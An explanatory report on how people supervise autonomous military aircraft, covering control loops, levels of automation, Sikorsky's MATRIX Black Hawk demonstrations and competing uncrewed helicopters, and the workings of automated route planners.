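# Operating Autonomous Military Aircraft: Supervisory Control, Automated Planners and Who Makes Which Decisions

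## From flying an aircraft to giving it a task

Some military aircraft no longer need anyone to steer them. A person enters a goal, such as delivering supplies to a clearing by nightfall, and software on board works out the route and manoeuvres and often picks the landing spot. A version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter flies this way from goals entered on a tablet, and the US Air Force intends its collaborative combat aircraft, a family of uncrewed jets, to fly missions alongside crewed fighters. People still make decisions about these flights, but the decisions differ from a pilot's, and people can make mistakes that a pilot would not. Engineers and psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1960s, at first with remotely controlled mechanical arms for use on the seabed and in space.

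### The loops of a flight

Control is a loop in which you measure the state of something, compare it with the state you want, correct it, and measure again. Flying an aircraft involves several such loops, one inside another. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) shows three for an uncrewed aircraft: motion, navigation, and management of the mission and payload. Its navigation loop includes both choosing a route and following it. An ordinary autopilot only follows a route, so it helps to treat these as separate loops, making four in all.

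The innermost control loop keeps the aircraft stable. It runs many times a second and must stay within the aircraft's aerodynamic limits, whatever the operator wants. The next loop out holds the aircraft to a path by turning, climbing or slowing until it is back on the line between two waypoints. The third loop sets that path, including the waypoints, their timing, and the route around threats and no-fly zones. The outermost loop covers decisions about the mission, which are what the flight is for, where the sensors should look, and whether the job is still worth doing.

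| Who is in charge | Stabilising | Following the path | Choosing the path | Choosing the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying by hand | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Pilot using an autopilot | Software | Software | Person | Person |
| Remote pilot with a stick | Person, over a data link | Person, over a data link | Person | Person |
| Operator | Software | Software | Software, within the operator's limits | Person |

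The table is a simplification. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer already converts the pilot's stick movements into commands to the control surfaces. A remote pilot can also switch on an autopilot, and commanders decide much of the mission before takeoff.

If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail as well. A person controlling every loop must therefore attend to the inner ones first, and flying by hand leaves little attention for the route or the mission. Cummings and colleagues cite numerous crashes of the Predator, an American reconnaissance and strike drone, as cases where people got these priorities wrong. They also draw a separate loop for monitoring the health of the aircraft's systems, which a busy person checks only now and then.

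*Controlling* an aircraft means steering it directly, with stick and pedals or by continuous remote commands. *Operating* it means giving it goals and limits and letting software decide how to meet them. The *operator* is the person who gives the goals and watches over the flight, whether or not that person can fly. Bamberger et al. (2006), at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, gave an early description of operating. In the concepts they were studying, the operator supplies high-level goals, constraints and resources, and the system fills in the details and chooses among courses of action. They thought such aircraft, if simple to launch, recover and maintain, would need no trained pilots, and that one soldier could in theory look after a whole swarm.

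The use of "operator" and "supervisor" varies. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) use "operator" for today's crew member who handles one vehicle on one mission, and "supervisor" for the person who will manage several vehicles and missions at once under the Pentagon's plans.

Nobody has settled which of the outer control loops software can handle. In 2007 Cummings and colleagues thought that the outermost loop required judgement and abstract reasoning that automation in general could not supply. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, identified one part of that loop as well suited to optimisation software, namely assigning dozens of vehicles, each with its own choice of sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. At the time, staffs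 still did this largely by hand.

### Supervisory control

*Supervisory control* is an arrangement in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer closes the control loop. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, its best-known theorist, traces it in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* to 1960s experiments on signal delay. Someone steering a distant robot arm over a slow link sees each movement late, and can work safely only by moving a little, waiting for the picture, and moving again. If a computer at the far end has a short-term goal and its own sensors, it can close the loop there, and the delay matters much less. The method also helped over fast links, because a machine that is about to hit something or drop what it holds has to react sooner than a distant person can.

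Sheridan modelled supervisory control on the way a human supervisor directs a human subordinate. The supervisor gives the subordinate goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, suggestions and orders. The subordinate reports progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. One computer communicates with the person, and another, at the remote site, runs the sensors and motors. The subordinate machine need not be far away, so the scheme applies whether a helicopter's operator is on board or on the ground.

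Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five roles. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, list them in the order in which they usually come. On a supply flight they might look like this:

1. Planning: before take-off the operator decides what the flight should achieve and within what limits, such as a fuel reserve or a valley to avoid.
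2. Instructing the computer, which Sheridan called teaching: the operator enters the goal and the limits in a form the software can use.
3. Monitoring: the operator checks that the flight is going as planned.
4. Intervening: the operator changes the goal, corrects the software or calls off the landing.
5. Learning: the operator takes what happened into the next plan.

The cycle can repeat within one flight. Harder tasks need more planning and instruction, and Chen and colleagues add that how much the operator needs to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the plan and instructions. An operator who leaves a power line off the map while planning may have to deal with it during the flight, when there is less time.

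Monitoring is the awkward role because the operator has almost nothing to do when nothing goes wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

While waiting, the supervisor has to maintain *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor may see that a helicopter has slowed down without realising that it has met a headwind, or may realise this but not work out that the fuel will run short before the landing zone. A pilot at the controls picks up much of this information while flying, but a supervisor has to get it from a display.

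Chen and colleagues list loss of situation awareness, overreliance and the decay of manual skill among the possible drawbacks of automation. They warn that when software makes every decision, supervision becomes a vigilance task and operators grow complacent. They prefer a degree of automation that leaves the operator with challenging but manageable work. Adding software to monitor the automation may not help, because, as Cook and Smallman observe, the operator then has to monitor that software too.

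### How much to hand over

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a computer has ten levels. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviews remote control of vehicles and manipulators that search for and recover objects under water. Chen and colleagues reproduce a later version, which runs roughly as follows.

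| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
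| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

The steps between the levels are uneven. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in how the person gives permission, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person is told afterwards.

At level 5, called *management by consent*, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. At level 6, called *management by exception*, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The practical difference is that if a distracted operator doesn't respond, the action is held up at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

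Neither management by consent nor management by exception has worked best in every experiment. Cummings and colleagues report that in studies by Ruff and co-workers in 2002 and 2004, people managing up to four uncrewed aircraft had the best performance, the best situation awareness ratings and the most trust under consent. But each approval adds to the operator's work. In other experiments with several aircraft, performance under consent dropped sharply as the workload rose, and exception could improve results when the job was to schedule and carry out high-level tasks. The extra approvals probably add little work when there is one aircraft and few decisions, but they may overwhelm an operator who is managing many aircraft.

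Cummings and colleagues still consider management by exception dangerous in military command, where situations are uncertain and an opponent is trying to make them more so. It encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, instead of checking. Their example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 war in Iraq, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. It is hard to say how much automation bias contributed because, according to the same account, the displays were confusing and often wrong and the crews lacked training. An operator who tried to check might have learned nothing useful in 15 seconds.

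### Why one level misleads

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They started from the premise that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. Their model rates automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can therefore be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. The ten levels above describe the deciding stage.

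For example, an operator might give an uncrewed cargo helicopter a delivery task instead of flying it. The operator would name a delivery point and a deadline, approve a route, and be able to reject the landing spot.

| Stage | Who does what | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors scan terrain and obstacles; the operator types in reports of enemy positions | High for terrain, low for threats |
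| Analysing it | Software computes slopes, clearances and fuel; the operator judges whether the threat reports are out of date | High for terrain, low for threats |
| Deciding | The operator picks the destination (level 1) and approves the route (level 5); software picks the landing spot unless the operator vetoes it (level 6) | Mixed |
| Acting | Software flies the aircraft | Close to complete |

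This flight's level of automation depends on the task. An engineer could call the steering fully autonomous but would rate the choice of route at 5, and the choice of destination is not automated at all. An average of these ratings would not accurately describe any of the three tasks.

The ratings can also change during a flight. Suppose the helicopter loses its data connection with the operator, which aviators call *lost link*. Nobody can then approve a new route, so the software must either choose one itself or follow an instruction given before take-off. Adolf and Andert's *Onboard Mission Management for a VTOL UAV Using Sequence and Supervisory Control* describes a small vertical-take-off drone at the German Aerospace Center whose level of autonomy changes in flight, either when the operator switches it or automatically when the link is lost.

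The Defense Science Board went further and urged the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy". Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found them unhelpful to designers and in some ways harmful. Levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the person. A mission also consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and each can have its own division of labour, which may change from one phase to the next. The idea of levels wrongly implies that autonomy comes in discrete steps and that designers can build a vehicle to run at one step for a whole mission.

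Instead of levels, the board proposed examining a design in terms of its users (from vehicle operator to team leader to mission commander), the phase of the mission, and the trade-offs the designer makes. For example, software that finds the best answer to an expected situation may be brittle in an unexpected one. The board had seen the effects of ignoring such trade-offs. As commanders' demands outgrew the capacity that designers had planned for, it became "not uncommon" for 170 people to support one combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft.

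The objection applies more to how the scale was used than to the scale itself. According to the board, Sheridan's levels described the state of interaction at a given moment, but the armed services turned them into a development plan in which each level was a milestone on the way to the next. The levels are still useful for describing a single decision at a single moment, and "consent" and "exception" are hard to discuss without them. The four-stage model partly answers the objection because it allows several ratings at once, but a designer who applies it only once to a whole mission repeats the earlier mistake with four ratings instead of one.

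Some researchers also question its psychology. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their fellow researcher Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that research should move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems of real operating environments.

### Teammate or tool

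*Human-machine teaming* is the military term for people and partly autonomous machines sharing a task, though its meaning varies among users. In the modest sense that Chen and colleagues report, the operator and the automation coordinate their work, depending on each other and exchanging information as members of a human team do. A designer should therefore work on that exchange as carefully as on the machine.

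In a 2008 experiment by Stubbs and colleagues, people worked with exploration robots in a simulated team spread around the globe. Some participants had a "robot proxy", a software assistant that helped with planning and supervised the less autonomous robots. They reported a stronger sense of collaboration than those without one, and they performed better and had a more accurate picture of what the robots could do.

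*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), uses "teaming" in the more ambitious sense, defining it as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. The survey says machines must become effective teammates "rather than mere tools". In its account, trust runs in both directions, and person and machine need a shared mental model, which is a common understanding of the task and of each other's roles.

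Human-factors researchers who prefer the term "supervised tool" accept the need for good coordination but object to what "teammate" implies. A human teammate knows why the mission matters, is accountable for mistakes, and may notice without being asked that the plan no longer makes sense, whereas a route planner has no stake in the outcome and cannot be held accountable. People who think of the planner as a colleague may rely on it more than its record justifies, and it can become unclear who is responsible after an accident. Calling it a tool keeps responsibility and decision authority (the power to make a given choice without someone else's approval) with people. It also encourages designers to provide clear displays and a working override rather than imitate a human partner.

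Sheridan doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He treated the machine as a subordinate, but he also called it simplistic and self-defeating to pose the problem as humans versus robots, and wanted research on how the two could cooperate. Much of the dispute is over the word "teammate", and both sides would probably ask for similar displays in a cockpit or ground station. Evidence could settle whether the word changes how much people rely on the software. The robot-proxy experiment didn't test this, because it compared people who had the assistant with people who did not. A test would have to give two groups the same assistant and introduce it to one as a teammate and to the other as a tool.

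## Helicopters that take goals from a tablet

Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that makes the Black Hawk, has developed MATRIX, the best-known system for operating a helicopter instead of controlling it. MATRIX combines sensors, computers, actuators that move the flight controls, and software that plans and follows a path. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the work through its ALIAS programme (Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System). According to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026), ALIAS began more than ten years ago to produce a removable kit that would automate much of the flying in existing aircraft.

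Sikorsky first tried MATRIX on an S-76B, a commercial helicopter, and began testing it on a Black Hawk in 2019. That Black Hawk is an *optionally piloted aircraft*, which can fly with or without a crew. In many of the demonstrations, a *safety pilot*, a qualified pilot ready to take over, has sat in the cockpit. These flights are weaker evidence than flights with nobody aboard, because the pilot could correct mistakes.

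### One supply flight

Company staff, DARPA and journalists have each described parts of how a MATRIX Black Hawk would deliver a load of water to a unit in the field.

A soldier at the loading point walks up to the helicopter with a tablet and starts the aircraft by pressing a button. The software runs the preflight checks. The soldier then enters the mission, and the helicopter takes off, or hovers while people attach a load underneath. Ramsey Bentley, who works in business development at Sikorsky, described this sequence in The War Zone's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise*.

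What the soldier enters is mostly a destination and a task. A Sikorsky test pilot, writing in Rotor & Wing's *Matrix* before the software had flown on a Black Hawk, gave the typical command as "take me to position X and do Y when we get there". With an older flight management system, a pilot would type in the waypoints one by one. The operator can also set constraints on the mission. Igor Cherepinsky, the director of Sikorsky's development group, explained in AIN's *Sikorsky Looks To Future with Matrix* that the machine takes the goals and constraints and produces a plan, which it then follows. The operator can edit the plan before take-off or in the air. (How a planner compares one route with another is a subject of its own, which the next section takes up.)

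It is less clear how much of the route the software works out. Cherepinsky contrasted MATRIX with existing drones, which he described as sophisticated autopilots following waypoints. The War Zone more modestly describes a "semi-autonomous" helicopter that flies preset routes, planned on the tablet beforehand or in the field, with some automatic obstacle avoidance. Both could be true if the software drafts a route, the operator accepts it, and the aircraft leaves it only to avoid something. But neither account gives the distance the aircraft may stray from an accepted route without approval. That distance would determine whether a detour belongs at level 5 of the ten-level scale, where a person approves it first, or at level 7, where the person hears about it afterwards.

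Once the helicopter is flying, its sensors detect obstacles missing from the map, such as a new power line or a parked truck. MATRIX uses cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In October 2018 Sikorsky and DARPA tested the S-76B at Fort Eustis in Virginia, flying it with test pilots aboard at treetop height and close to wires. Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It's Not A.I.)* reports that the aircraft could detect and avoid wires, towers and moving vehicles.

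The operator's instructions are least precise about the landing. At Fort Eustis, people tapped the tablet to show roughly where the aircraft should land, and the aircraft used lidar to find a safe place there. DARPA (2018) describes one landing in which the helicopter adjusted its approach to avoid a vehicle. The Army pilot operating it, Lt. Col. Carl Ott, had first used the tablet three days earlier.

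If the unit moves while the water is on its way, the operator can change the task or, as Ott put it, "re-suggest, re-route or re-plan on the fly". The operator can redraw the route by hand or order the helicopter to hover at a chosen point and height. Different people can give the orders at different stages, so the soldier who loaded the water might hand over to one at the delivery point, who decides when to unload. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025) describes a visiting Marine Corps team using a tablet to summon a Black Hawk carrying a slung load from eight miles away, but does not state whether pilots were aboard.

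Distance matters little as long as the data link works. In October 2024 Stephanie Hill, a Lockheed Martin executive who is not a pilot, commanded a Black Hawk in Connecticut from Washington, about 300 miles away, to take off, hover, fly a circuit and land. Safety pilots were in the cockpit. Lockheed Martin's *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away* (2024) also credits MATRIX with avoiding threats and carrying out emergency procedures, but this flight did little to test either.

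### When something breaks

MATRIX runs through the aircraft's checklists throughout the flight. Cherepinsky told AIN that the system can land the helicopter quickly if something the mission depends on fails. Sikorsky had demonstrated an automatic return to base by early 2022. If the link to the operator fails, the software still produces a plan and handles unexpected events, though Cherepinsky said it was no "end-all, be-all sort of intelligence".

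The test pilot in Rotor & Wing said that with a pilot aboard, the software may diagnose a fault and propose the right emergency procedure, but the pilot in command has the final say before anyone shuts down a critical system. Helicopter crews already follow a similar rule. Two pilots must agree before one of them takes such a step, which guards against errors such as shutting down the wrong engine.

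An engine failure may leave no time for agreement. The pilot then has to lower the collective lever at once and glide down in autorotation, with air flowing up through the rotor to keep it turning. The test pilot wrote that the software could work out the best landing site several times a second, and could fly the whole descent if the pilot wished or was incapacitated. At that time Sikorsky had tried this only in a simulator.

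An uninhabited helicopter has no pilot aboard to make the final decision. DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022) records two such flights at Fort Campbell in Kentucky, on 5 and 7 February 2022, the first lasting 30 minutes. The announcement described handling system failures as an aim of ALIAS. DARPA (2026) later added that the 2022 flight had included responses to simulated failures, but did not list them. The testers presumably chose those failures in advance, so the flight is better evidence of how ALIAS handles faults that engineers have planned for than of how it handles unexpected ones.

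### When the aircraft and the person on the ground disagree

The person waiting for the water and the helicopter bringing it have different information about the landing site. The person may know that one side of the field is mined, or that a casualty cannot be carried far. The helicopter's lidar may detect a slope or a tree stump that the person has not noticed.

The US Navy faced this problem in an earlier project for resupplying Marines, the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS). Aurora Flight Sciences fitted a Huey helicopter with lidar and planning software and demonstrated it at Quantico, Virginia, in December 2017, with a safety pilot aboard. A Marine requested a delivery on a tablet, and the aircraft examined the site as it approached. With a system like this, if the requested spot is unsafe, the aircraft can propose another that is flat and clear, but only the Marine can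 judge whether a delivery there would be useful.

A version of the same problem arose in MATRIX's 2018 tests. During simulated pickups of cargo and casualties, a loadmaster on the ground gave directions by tablet while someone on board also gave directions, and the computer mediated between them. Breaking Defense does not explain whose instructions prevailed when they conflicted. If the latest command always took priority, a soldier who could not see the wires could undo a pilot's correction. Giving priority to the person on board would prevent this, but flights with nobody on board would need a different rule.

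Asking for approval also takes time, and a helicopter waiting near the ground for an answer is an easy target. More recent systems may skip that step. Jamison's *Airbus, Shield AI, L3Harris, Parry Labs Complete Autonomous H145 Test* describes a test in which an Airbus H145 assessed its landing zone, detected obstructions and redirected to alternative sites. Jamison doesn't mention whether anyone had to approve those sites or whether a pilot was aboard.

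### Northern Strike

The most detailed evidence about an operator who cannot fly comes from Northern Strike 25-2, a National Guard exercise held in Michigan in August 2025. Lockheed Martin, the maker, reports in *U.S. Soldier Becomes First To Plan And Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) that an Army National Guard sergeant first class who was not an aviator trained for less than an hour and then planned and commanded missions with the tablet.

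The sergeant, aboard a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, directed a resupply flight of 70 nautical miles (130 km). After people unloaded the cargo, he had the helicopter fly oval patterns over the lake while soldiers on board made two parachute drops from different heights. In another trial, the helicopter hovered while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound (about 1,300 kg) water tank. It then made six hovering pickups of launch tubes for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Finally, a soldier whom the company describes as untrained commanded a simulated casualty pickup from inside the helicopter. It landed on rough ground so that the patient could be moved to a piloted Black Hawk.

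The War Zone reports that a safety pilot flew on every sortie because the exercise took place in civilian-managed airspace with strict rules on uncrewed aircraft. The company's release does not mention the safety pilot.

Official confirmation of the rest is hard to find. A photo caption by the Michigan National Guard's Stephan (2025), in *DARPA tests autonomous UH-60M Black Hawk at Northern Strike 25-2*, confirms that DARPA was testing an autonomous Black Hawk at Camp Grayling on 3 August, but does not mention the sergeant, his training or the missions. The caption identifies the helicopter as a UH-60M, whereas Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration Of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) describes the company's optionally piloted test aircraft as a UH-60A, an older model.

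Even by the maker's account, the sergeant had a good deal of help from soldiers, who released the parachute loads and attached the slung ones. The company reports that the water-tank pickup needed no pilot intervention, but it does not say whether that was true of every flight, or how many missions someone had to replan or abandon. Training a non-pilot briefly was not new. In 2018, Cherepinsky told reporters, a non-pilot with 45 minutes of training had operated the S-76B for almost an hour. The two trials make it plausible that people can quickly learn to enter tasks, but they offer little evidence about what an operator with an hour's training does when the software produces a bad plan.

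The automated helicopter may hover better than one flown by a human. Bentley told The War Zone that pilots take years to learn to hold a helicopter over a load they cannot see. They normally rely on a crew chief who leans out of the aircraft to guide them. Sikorsky, the manufacturer, says soldiers on the ground told it that the automated helicopter was steadier. That praise is second-hand and comes from an interested party, but holding a fixed position against the wind is the kind of inner-loop task that software does well.

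### Aircraft under test in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the Army announced that it had received a MATRIX Black Hawk of its own, the H-60Mx. Electronic flight controls replace the mechanical ones, so the computer can operate the aircraft's controls. A crew can fly it from the cockpit, supervise it from a ground station or leave it to carry out a mission alone. Army test pilots and engineers planned to spend the following months testing how well people could control it from the ground and how well it performed realistic missions by itself. Military Times reports that the tests would also include flight with a reduced crew. The Army wants to use the results to develop a kit for hundreds of Black Hawks.

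Lockheed Martin's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026), published a month later, already calls the technology mature. It cites more than 1,000 flight hours, 500 successful demonstrations and 100 trained operators, and describes two Black Hawks flying autonomously side by side. It doesn't state whether the two Black Hawks had pilots aboard or how many demonstrations failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

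Sikorsky's U-Hawk goes further by removing the cockpit. The company fitted a UH-60L, an older Black Hawk, with clamshell doors and a loading ramp where the pilots used to sit, which gives it 25% more cargo space. When Sikorsky unveiled the aircraft in October 2025, it expected a first flight in 2026. A year later, Defense Daily's *Sikorsky's Unmanned U-Hawk Enters Flight Test Program, Sees 'More Interest' From Marines* reported that it had entered a flight test programme. But The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program* cites a 12 October 2026 report that the prototype had not yet flown, and a Sikorsky manager's promise of a first flight "later this year". An earlier target of mid-2026 had passed.

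Airbus is developing a competitor, the MQ-72C, for a Marine Corps supply programme. It is an uncrewed version of the Army's UH-72 Lakota helicopter. In early tests, software from Shield AI handled take-off, navigation and landing (ExecutiveBiz, *Airbus, Partners Conduct Second Lakota Connector Flight Test*). Airbus then showed an autonomous Lakota to the Army in Huntsville, Alabama, in early October 2026 (Defense Daily, *Airbus Demos Unmanned Lakota For Army*). The helicopter found its own way around no-fly zones that appeared during flight (Udinmwen, 2026, *Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away*). It flew five demonstrations with a safety pilot who never touched the controls.

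The rerouting is a more demanding test than flying an agreed route, because the constraints changed after take-off. It also shows a useful division of labour, in which people decide where the aircraft may not go and the software works out how to respond. A no-fly zone is an easy constraint to state, though, because it has a boundary the software can check. An instruction to avoid anywhere the enemy might have moved to would be much harder.

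Near Earth Autonomy and its partners are converting another UH-60L, the RUC-60, to carry up to 8,000 pounds of cargo for the Army. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) describes flights at Tullahoma, Tennessee, on 19 November. The helicopter took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet and checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Operators more than 45 nautical miles away also ordered it to hold. Ryan calls the aircraft optionally piloted but does not say whether a pilot was aboard.

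### Who makes each decision

The published accounts allow a rough division of the decisions in a supply flight. They are fullest for MATRIX.

| Decision | MATRIX | Other helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Operator, who can change it in flight | Operator or ground user |
| Route | Software drafts it; the operator can edit it | MQ-72C: software reroutes around new no-fly zones |
| Height | Operator can set a hover height; software keeps clear of terrain and obstacles | RUC-60: software follows the terrain at 300 feet |
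| Landing spot | Operator names the area; software finds a safe spot in it | RUC-60: software checks for slopes and hazards; AACUS: aircraft and ground user settle it between them |
| Abort | Operator can redirect the aircraft; software can cut the flight short after a critical failure; any safety pilot can take over | RUC-60: operator can order a hold |
| Emergency action | Software, but a pilot on board has the final say before anyone shuts down a critical system | Little published |

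Both the operator and the software can end a flight, which could cause trouble. For example, an operator whose unit is short of ammunition may accept a risk that the software's rules do not allow. Sikorsky's public accounts do not explain whether the operator can then overrule the software, or whether the order would reach the aircraft in time.

Who makes emergency decisions also depends on whether a pilot is aboard. Without one, the final decision on an engine shutdown could fall to the software or to an operator on the ground, who may have no training in engines and may have lost the link to the aircraft.

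The machine can also supervise the pilot. Breaking Defense reports that MATRIX is always at least partly on and monitors the crew even when they fly by hand. It can take over if they are about to crash. The test pilot in Rotor & Wing imagined a future version that could reject a pilot's input in extreme cases, depending on the autonomy level the pilot had selected.

### Why the software is deterministic

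In 2018 Cherepinsky insisted that MATRIX was not artificial intelligence in the modern sense. Sikorsky chose deterministic software, in which a given input always produces the same output. Breaking Defense gives two reasons for avoiding machine learning. A system that learns from large amounts of data can produce a wrong answer, which in an aircraft might mean flying into a mountain, and people cannot work out how it produced an answer, right or wrong.

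Repeatable behaviour helps with certification, the process by which an authority accepts an aircraft as safe. Engineers can repeat a test with one condition changed and know that any difference in the result came from that change. If something goes wrong in flight, they can feed the recorded data back into the software and reproduce the fault. Cherepinsky still held to this approach in 2022, when he told AIN that MATRIX does not rely on machine learning for decisions in which a failure would be catastrophic. That leaves room for machine learning in other decisions.

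Being able to trace a decision back to rules that people wrote is a bigger advantage of conventional software than repeatability. A trained neural network whose settings no longer change can also give the same output for the same input, so repeatability alone doesn't explain the choice.

An operator may still find a deterministic helicopter hard to predict. Wind and light vary, and lidar readings differ slightly on each approach to a field. A small difference could move the landing spot from one side of a ditch to the other. The software would have followed its rules both times, but an operator watching a tablet would see only that the landing spot had changed. Determinism also doesn't make the rules correct. If an engineer sets the wrong slope limit, the helicopter will make the same mistake every time it encounters the same slope.

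Sikorsky also lets other companies write software that directs the aircraft. Bentley told The War Zone that in April 2025 a company called Rain used the optionally piloted Black Hawk to demonstrate firefighting in California. The War Zone does not report whether a pilot was aboard. People designated an area of interest. Rain's software then located the fire with the helicopter's infrared camera, chose the hot spot and the approach, and commanded the route and the release of the water. Testing MATRIX alone would not show whether Rain's software had picked the right part of the fire. Cherepinsky said that in military use MATRIX would not make decisions about weapons, and would keep the aircraft safe independently of the weapons systems.

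### Do operators fly these aircraft?

"Operators – not pilots – fly U-Hawks" is a heading in Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Converts BLACK HAWK® into U-Hawk™, A Battle-Ready Autonomous UAS* (2025). In 2018, Sikorsky had described its aim as giving pilots a computerised co-pilot. Breaking Defense reported that an aircraft might fly a low-risk supply run by itself, but that flights with passengers or into combat zones would have at least one pilot. The test pilot in Rotor & Wing insisted that the company was not replacing the pilot. When The War Zone asked in 2025 about carrying people in the cabin with nobody in the cockpit, Bentley said that was the customer's decision.

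The operator doesn't fly the helicopter in the sense of controlling it. The software runs all the inner control loops and makes many choices that a pilot used to make while flying, including how to get around a wire, exactly where to put the wheels down and, with nobody aboard, which emergency procedure to start.

A second group of decisions has moved to the designers. Months or years before a flight, they must set the steepest slope on which the software will allow a landing. They must also decide how far the aircraft should stay from power lines, which failures are serious enough to end a mission, and what the aircraft should do if it loses its link. Pilots have always worked from manuals that engineers wrote, but they could depart from the manual when the situation called for it. An operator can make an exception only if the designers have provided a way to do so, and may not know that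 a limit exists until it prevents a landing.

The operator decides where the load should go, how urgently, and whether it is still worth sending. Commanders decide whether to accept the risk, and people still do some physical work, such as hooking up a load. The operator's decisions require knowledge of the mission more than of aerodynamics, which supports Sikorsky's case for operators who are not pilots. A later section discusses whether those operators need flying skill when something goes wrong.

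None of the demonstrations has yet had a non-pilot operate an aircraft with nobody on board.

| Demonstration | Who operated it | Pilots on board |
|---|---|---|
| S-76B, Fort Eustis, 2018 | Army pilots; on one flight a non-pilot | Yes |
| Black Hawk, Fort Campbell, 2022 | Sikorsky | No, nobody aboard |
| Black Hawk, commanded from Washington, 2024 | Company executive, not a pilot | Yes |
| Black Hawk, Northern Strike, 2025 | National Guard sergeant, not a pilot | Yes |
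| Black Hawk, for the Marine Corps, 2025 | Marine Corps team | Not stated |
| MQ-72C, Huntsville, 2026 | Not stated | Yes |
| RUC-60, Tullahoma, 2026 | Operators on the ground | Not stated |

Lockheed Martin said Northern Strike was the first time a soldier, rather than a trained test pilot or engineer, had full command of the Black Hawk. If so, the operators of the empty helicopter in 2022 were probably specialists. The U-Hawk will have no cockpit for a safety pilot, so if a soldier with an hour's training operates it, that soldier will have to catch any mistake the software misses.

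## How an automated planner chooses, and where it fails

A soldier who taps a destination on a tablet leaves the route to an *automated planner*, software that searches for a route, schedule or task assignment that meets a stated goal. Helicopter makers publish little about how their planners choose, but researchers at MIT have described theirs in much more detail. Their system, OPS-USERS, sends a small team of uncrewed aircraft and boats to find moving targets, track them and, with a person's approval, destroy the hostile ones. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, explains how the system works and measures how much people improve its performance.

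### The map and the threats

A planner starts with a map of the terrain and fixed obstacles. It also needs estimates of anything that moves or that nobody has found yet, such as enemy air defences on a supply flight or, in OPS-USERS, the targets themselves. OPS-USERS keeps a probability map for this. The software divides the area into cells and gives each cell a probability, p, of containing at least one undiscovered target. When a sensor observes a fraction f of the cell, the software updates the probability:

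new p = p × (1 − f)

If a cell has a probability of 20% and a drone looks at half of it, the figure falls to 10%. Targets move, though, so probability also spreads back in from neighbouring cells. The chance that a target moves from one cell to a given neighbour in one time step is

v × dt ÷ (n × e)

where v is the target's expected speed, dt is the length of the time step, n is the number of unobstructed cells next to it, and e is the length of the cell's edge. If the targets are fast, a searched area soon becomes worth searching again.

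Someone has to estimate the speed before the mission, and a bad estimate will send the drones back too early or too late. The model also assumes that targets do not react to the drones. If a truck driver hears a drone and parks under trees in a cell the drone has just searched, the map will show a low probability where the truck is. The planner does not account for uncertainty about the drones themselves either, such as whether a sensor has started to fail.

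### Limits and prices

Designers can make a planner account for a factor in two ways. The first is a *hard constraint*, a rule that every plan must obey. In OPS-USERS, each vehicle must return to base before its fuel runs out, so the planner rejects any task that would prevent this. The second is to include the factor in the *objective function*, the formula the planner uses to score plans, so that it can be traded off against other factors. The original objective function in OPS-USERS raised a plan's score according to the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and lowered it according to the time vehicles spent travelling between tasks.

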